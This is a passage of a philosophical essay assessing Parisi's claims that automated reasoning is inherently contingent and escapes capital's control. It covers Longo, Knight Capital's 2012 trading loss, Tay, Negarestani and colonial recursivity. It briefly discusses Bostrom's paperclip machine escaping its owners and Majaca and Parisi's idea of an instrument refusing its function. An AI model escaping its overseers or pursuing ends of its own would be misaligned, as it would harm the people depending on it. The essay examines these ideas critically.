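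In *The Contingency of Process* (2024), the media theorist Mark Hansen rejects the idea of computation in itself. He argues that every computation is a concrete act involving particular data, hardware and electricity. Drawing on Whitehead's view that every actual occasion has both a physical and a mental side, he concludes that a purely formal contingency is an abstraction from such acts. He suggests that if contingency were already present in the axioms, a computation would be contingent before it happened. This is a strong objection to Fazi, and it also applies to Parisi, who relies on Whitehead too.

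Hansen's alternative also has a difficulty, because engineers design digital circuits to ignore small variations in voltage, so the physical details of a run usually make no difference to its result. They matter more when a computer takes measurements. Hansen takes from Longo the point that every measurement is approximate, and that differences too small to measure can grow into large ones. A weather forecast can go wrong in this way even though the program would give the same forecast again from the same readings. This unpredictability is real, but it depends on how the program relates to the weather. Hansen would probably refuse to call it either internal or external, since he treats that division as another abstraction.

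Longo's view is the furthest from Parisi's. She cites his earlier work when discussing the view that computing is deterministic, which she thinks no longer fits newer systems. Longo still describes computers as discrete-state machines that rewrite signs according to rules, and calls the digital computer an "exact, iterating machine". His description fits a closed program better than hers does.

He is less convincing when he infers that such machines cannot invent. His example is the sum of the first n whole numbers, a problem that Gauss supposedly solved at the age of seven. Gauss wrote the numbers forwards and then backwards underneath, so each of the n columns added up to n + 1 and the sum was n(n + 1)/2. A computer can easily check this formula, Longo says, but someone has to think of it first. The Unique Games proof is hard to reconcile with that limit. Longo could object that Khot had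 already stated the conjecture, whereas mathematicians do not usually start from a finished formula. But he also says that even Fermat's last theorem, stated centuries before its proof, required deep new ideas, and the new code seems to be such an idea.

### Generative AI

Fazi does not use systems that write text and make images as evidence for Parisi's claim, though they might seem the best evidence for it because they routinely produce things their makers did not foresee. She classes machine learning as inductive computing, which extracts patterns from past examples, and associates generative AI with external contingency. The "generative" in "generative AI" refers to a type of statistical model, whereas Fazi applies the word to all computation. She also criticises the habit of calling a system creative because its output resembles human work, and would rather ask what creation is.

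In *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, Longo explains why a chatbot's answers vary. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of text. If it always chose the most probable token, he says, the same question would always get the same answer. Developers therefore add randomness. In top-k sampling, the system picks at random from the k most probable tokens, and in top-p sampling it picks from a set of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value.

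These systems do use randomness, then, but engineers put it there. An ordinary random-number generator is deterministic, a physical source such as the heat fluctuations Longo mentions lies outside the program, and neither involves Omega.

Longo compares the results to hurricanes and clouds, whose shapes are unpredictable and always new but not creative. He thinks real novelty depends on meaning, which comes from living bodies and their history. Surprising outputs cannot settle this philosophical claim. He also makes a more testable claim, that language models cannot produce the proofs by contradiction that classical logic needs, because the chains of connections are too long. The 2026 proofs are strong evidence against this second claim. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, uses the axiom of choice, from which Lean derives the classical logic behind proof by contradiction.

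## Whether capital can contain machine thought

Parisi ends her essay with the political argument that capital cannot completely reduce automated reasoning to a tool, and critics cannot completely explain it as one, because it has no end fixed in advance. Chaitin's mathematics doesn't establish that premise, but the conclusion is worth testing separately because software often does surprise its owners, whatever the reason. The question is whether surprising results are enough to free a machine from the purposes of whoever runs it.

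### Second nature and alien thought

Parisi suggests that automation is becoming a "second nature", in which purposeless and impersonal thought tends to replace reasoning directed at a final end. The critics she is answering had used the phrase as an accusation. Georg Lukács, and later Adorno, used it for social arrangements that people have made but experience as laws of nature, as when a manager blames "the market" for layoffs. Parisi applies it to trading programs that have become increasingly independent of human understanding. A follower of Adorno would ask who set the programs running and who profits from them, and the answer would not depend on whether anyone understands the programs.

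She also calls this thought "alien", meaning that it can change its own starting conditions and express ends that do not match those of organic thought. Lushetich (2021), in *How many angels can dance on the head of a pin?*, traces the term to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that any other intelligence, however great, must be alien to the human domain. Weizenbaum claimed only that such an intelligence would be different, not that it would have ends of its own.

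It is hard to see how thought can be purposeless and also have ends. Parisi may mean that nobody sets the ends beforehand and they form while the program runs. But then she needs a way to tell an end from a mere effect, since a river reaches the sea without having the sea as its end. One sign of a real end might be that the system finds another route when something blocks the first, but Parisi proposes no such test.

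Parisi's closing sentence suggests that if automation has become a machine ecology infected with randomness, neither capitalism nor its critics can contain automation's tendency to overcome axiomatic truths. She includes the critics because she thinks they share capitalism's assumption that a final end must govern reasoning. Elsewhere she is more cautious. She warns against greeting the incomputable with "naïve enthusiasm", and admits that computing infinity is central to the way capital profits from intelligence, including automated intelligence. At one point she says only that machine thought may be "calculable but not necessarily totalizable by technocapitalism".

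### A casino and a trading firm

Unpredictable results do not answer the charge of instrumental reason, which concerns whose ends a process serves and whether anyone examines them. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and nobody can predict where the ball will land. A one-euro bet on a single number wins 35 euros with probability 1/37 and otherwise loses the euro, so the player's average result is:

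35 × 1/37 − 1 × 36/37 = −1/37.

This is an average loss of about 2.7 cents per euro, the same as for bets on red or black. If customers place a million one-euro bets on red, each on a separate spin, the casino can expect to make about €27,000. About 95 per cent of the time it will make between €25,000 and €29,000. The wheel's randomness is also part of the casino's instrument for making money, since a customer who could predict the wheel would soon bankrupt the casino.

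Parisi could object that the odds of roulette never change, whereas she is describing computation that revises its own rules. But a company can profit from that too. Suppose a retailer lets a program rewrite its pricing rules every night and keeps a new version only if profits rise. Perhaps nobody at the company can foresee the next version, or even understand it, but every version it keeps has served the company's end. The company contains the program by selecting among its results. This works only if the company can measure the results and stop the program in time.

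Knight Capital failed to do this on 1 August 2012. Knight was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight's automated router was processing 212 small customer orders when it began sending millions of orders into the market. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

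The loss can be explained without incomputability. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function called Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending these once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the software without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server the switch turned Power Peg back on, and it kept sending orders because it had no working counter.

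A test of this particular program would very probably have exposed the fault, although the failure looks a little like the halting problem because a process that should have stopped did not. The SEC also found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a simple calculation. Before the market opened, Knight's own system sent staff 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error, and nobody acted on them. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

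Knight's loss counts against the view that automation always serves the firm that runs it. It doesn't show a machine forming ends of its own, because the server was carrying out instructions that Knight's programmers had written years before. The error also didn't hurt capital in general as it hurt Knight. The SEC notes that some other traders got better prices because of it, so they gained part of what Knight lost.

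### Use without total control

Parisi's case is stronger if she starts from what companies do not measure. The retailer in the example selects its pricing program by profit alone. The program might also change when people shop or what they cook, and the company might neither notice nor benefit. She can accept that capital uses automated reasoning every day and still deny that capital controls everything this reasoning does.

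This reply is sound but modest. Employers also use roads, schools and language without controlling all their effects, but that does not show that these things think. Capital can also make a profit without total control. Parisi herself cites the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari to support the view that capital must stay open to contingency and unpredictable change as it extends into more of life. If they are right, firms may later profit from what they cannot control now.

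*The Incalculability of the Generated Text* (2024), an article by Alžbeta Kuchtová in *Philosophy and Technology*, makes a related argument about text written by machines. She considers the capitalisation of data and algorithms a real problem, but she blames political systems that allow it and denies that it is essential to how AI works. Her examples of other uses of AI include translation for speakers of small languages and a Slovak poetry collection published in 2020 under the name of the neural network that generated it. These examples support her argument well without depending on Omega.

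Kuchtová also tries to connect Parisi's incomputable with the philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea that words never mean exactly the same thing when repeated in a new context. No calculation can therefore settle everything a text will mean, whether a person or a machine wrote it. That may well be true, but it applies equally to advertising slogans, which can still sell products however many meanings readers find in them.

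Lushetich agrees with Parisi that AI is more than an extension of instrumental rationality. She illustrates this with Marcel Duchamp's *Three Standard Stoppages*. Duchamp dropped metre-long strings from a height of one metre and used the curves they formed as templates for new "metres", so he followed a strict procedure with results he could not foresee. The example fits Parisi's internal contingency less well, because gravity, air and the flexible string shaped the curves. Lushetich also warns against forcing alien thought and the instrumental algorithms that regulate health, education, justice and finance into a single theory. Parisi would have done well to follow this advice, because an insurer's automatic rejection of a claim does not become less instrumental when some other program is unpredictable.

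The philosopher Ray Brassier used Chaitin to think about capitalism before Parisi did, in a 2004 essay, "Nihil Unbound: Remarks on Subtractive Ontology and Thinking Capitalism", which Parisi's essay does not cite. readthis.wtf's *Notes on the Incalculable Real and Chaitin’s Omega* credit Brassier with using Chaitin against Alain Badiou, a French philosopher who treats mathematics as the theory of being and holds that truths exceed any ordered body of knowledge. The notes replace that excess with a mass of uncomputable reality, and say that it can enter the system only through new axioms, one for each bit of Omega. On this account, the uncomputable stays outside a given system until someone adds it, which is closer to Chaitin than Parisi's view that it is inside every running program.

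### Instruments that examine their ends

In her later work Parisi asks more directly how an instrument could have ends. In *The Incomputable and Instrumental Possibility* (2016), she and the curator Antonia Majaca leave out Chaitin and look for someone who could act politically from the position of an instrument. Their model is Lilith Iyapo, the heroine of Octavia Butler's science-fiction trilogy *Lilith's Brood*. Lilith wakes centuries after a nuclear war, held by aliens who want to combine their DNA with that of the surviving humans. The aliens need her as the mother of a new species, and she works from within that role instead of simply refusing it.

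Majaca and Parisi argue that an instrument becomes a subject by insisting that it is more than its function, and that its usefulness gives its refusal power. A strike works the same way, because the employer needs the work. Their argument addresses the problem of whose ends the instrument serves, which the 2015 essay largely left aside. But Lilith can refuse because she already cares what happens to her and to other people, and Majaca and Parisi do not show that software cares about anything in a comparable way.

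The meaning of "incomputable" has also changed here to cover whatever in a person or in politics escapes data profiles and prediction. Majaca and Parisi connect it with abduction, Charles Sanders Peirce's term for forming a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact, as a doctor does when she guesses that a rare disease is causing odd symptoms. They contend that automated surveillance relies on deduction and induction and never reaches a truly new hypothesis. They also warn that celebrating errors for their own sake leads to "depoliticized, naive triumphalism", which is a good reason not to treat Knight Capital's loss as a victory over finance.

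In "Instrumentality, or the Time of Inhuman Thinking", an essay for *Technosphere Magazine*, Parisi discusses human extinction and the singularity, which she describes as advanced AI fully replacing humans. She objects that this image, like the transhumanist hope of merging with machines, still treats machines as means of overcoming human limits. Her own discussion of extinction follows the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who asked how thought could continue after the death of the sun destroys every body on Earth. Thought would need hardware that does not depend on the Earth. It would also have to do more than combine symbols by given rules, since for Lyotard thinking means waiting, painfully, for rules we do not yet have. Parisi asks whether a machine could ever do this or would remain a giant store of recombined memories. She thinks inhuman thought is possible, but she does not discuss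 how likely extinction is or how to prevent it.

She is more dismissive in the 2019 article *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality*, which cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on the danger to human autonomy but calls the idea of a coming superintelligence "hype" and "the image of anti-thinking par excellence". Bostrom's position is closer to hers than this implies, because he too imagines machines whose ends do not match human ones. In his best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Such a machine would have escaped its owners, and capital with them, but it would still be an extreme case of instrumental reason, because it would pursue its goal without evaluating whether paperclips are worth making. Its alien ends could also be far worse for people than profit.

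The same article contains Parisi's best answer to the problem of unexamined ends. She now cites Horkheimer directly, and turns from his account of instrumentality to John Dewey's *Essays in Experimental Logic* (1916). She takes from Dewey the idea that people work out their ends while trying out the means. For example, a town that plans a bypass to shorten journeys might learn from surveys that residents care more about children crossing the road safely, and decide to slow the traffic instead. If machines could reason like this, they would still be instruments, but the criticism of instrumental reason would not apply to them.

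Parisi argues that computation already has this experimental character. She repeats the mistaken claim that output always exceeds input, but she also draws on the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, for whom a mathematical statement becomes true only at the time it is proved. Parisi compares this to a program whose result nobody knows until it has run. The comparison is reasonable, but waiting for a result is different from revising a goal, as the town did when it changed its plan because of what the survey showed.

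Parisi takes her examples of machines that revise their goals from art. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in 2016 and withdrew it a day later, after it had started producing racist and homophobic messages. Parisi accepts that the original Tay was limited to what it had learned from existing data. In Zach Blas and Jemima Wyman's video installation *im here to learn so :))))))* (2017), Tay returns as a three-dimensional avatar, complains about how companies exploit female AI assistants, and says that humans now have to learn from it. Parisi describes this Tay as doubting what it was instructed to learn. But two artists rebuilt it to make a political point, so its speeches are better evidence that the artists have doubts than that a chatbot does.

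Mentor (2025), in *Objeto alien, extração infinita, ou das inteligências artificiais*, compares Parisi with the philosopher Reza Negarestani, who gives a different account of how a machine might examine its ends. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani defines intelligence as the ability to take part in practices of giving reasons under shared norms that the participants can revise. An AI would become a subject by justifying its actions and answering for them, and would not need to resemble a human. For Parisi, as Mentor reads her, machine thought comes from deviation and indeterminacy that no prior norm can contain.

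Negarestani has the stronger answer to Horkheimer. Anyone who has to justify an end must examine it, whereas a deviation comes with no reason to prefer it. Random variation in a bank's credit model might lead it to approve a loan it would otherwise have refused, or to refuse one to somebody who badly needs it. Mentor takes his main worry about Negarestani from Elzahra Osman, who argues that a universal standard of reason can repeat colonial hierarchies because it leaves out ways of thinking that it does not recognise. This is a serious objection to how actual institutions decide which reasons count. But Osman supports it with reasons, which suggests that it can at least be considered within the practice Negarestani describes.

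### Recursion and colonial capitalism

In 2015 Parisi contrasted machine thought with "organic thought", as if all humans shared one set of ends. Parisi (2021), in *Interactive Computation and Artificial Epistemologies*, gives up this assumption and draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's sociogenic principle, that society as well as biology shapes what it is to be human. Parisi argues that models of automated cognition, whether based on the brain or on formal logic, contain their own account of where humans and human intelligence come from. Engineers who measure a machine against human reasoning, for example, have already decided whose reasoning to use as the standard. This makes "alien thought" a less useful phrase, since a form of reasoning may be alien to some people and familiar to others. Through ludics, the logic of interaction, she now looks for rules that arise locally instead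 of a universal formal system.

*Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics* (Dixon-Román and Parisi, 2025) takes the argument further from its starting point and is about recursivity, in which a process feeds its results back into itself. Mentor explains the political side of this idea using a 2020 paper in which Dixon-Román and Parisi hold that colonial statistics fixed racial categories and that present-day AI keeps reproducing the racial hierarchy. For example, if a police force sends most patrols to the districts with the most past arrests, it will make more arrests there, and the new figures will seem to justify the old ones.

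This nearly reverses the 2015 essay, in which Parisi thought that a process able to revise its own rules would exceed capital's plans for it. Dixon-Román and Parisi now connect recursivity and contingency with how colonial capitalism reconfigures itself. They doubt that even technodiversity, the growth of different technical traditions, would be enough to break with it. Contingency still matters to them, but as a sign of dispossessed people's continuous rebellion, which recursive systems have to tame.

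They call this rebellion noise, and say that it is always there and nobody can cancel it out. This would be misleading as a claim about engineering, because Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that suitable coding can make errors on a noisy channel as rare as one likes, provided the transmission rate is below a certain limit. In political terms, it means that no system of control has ever ended resistance to it. Historians can test that claim, and it does not depend on Chaitin's mathematics.
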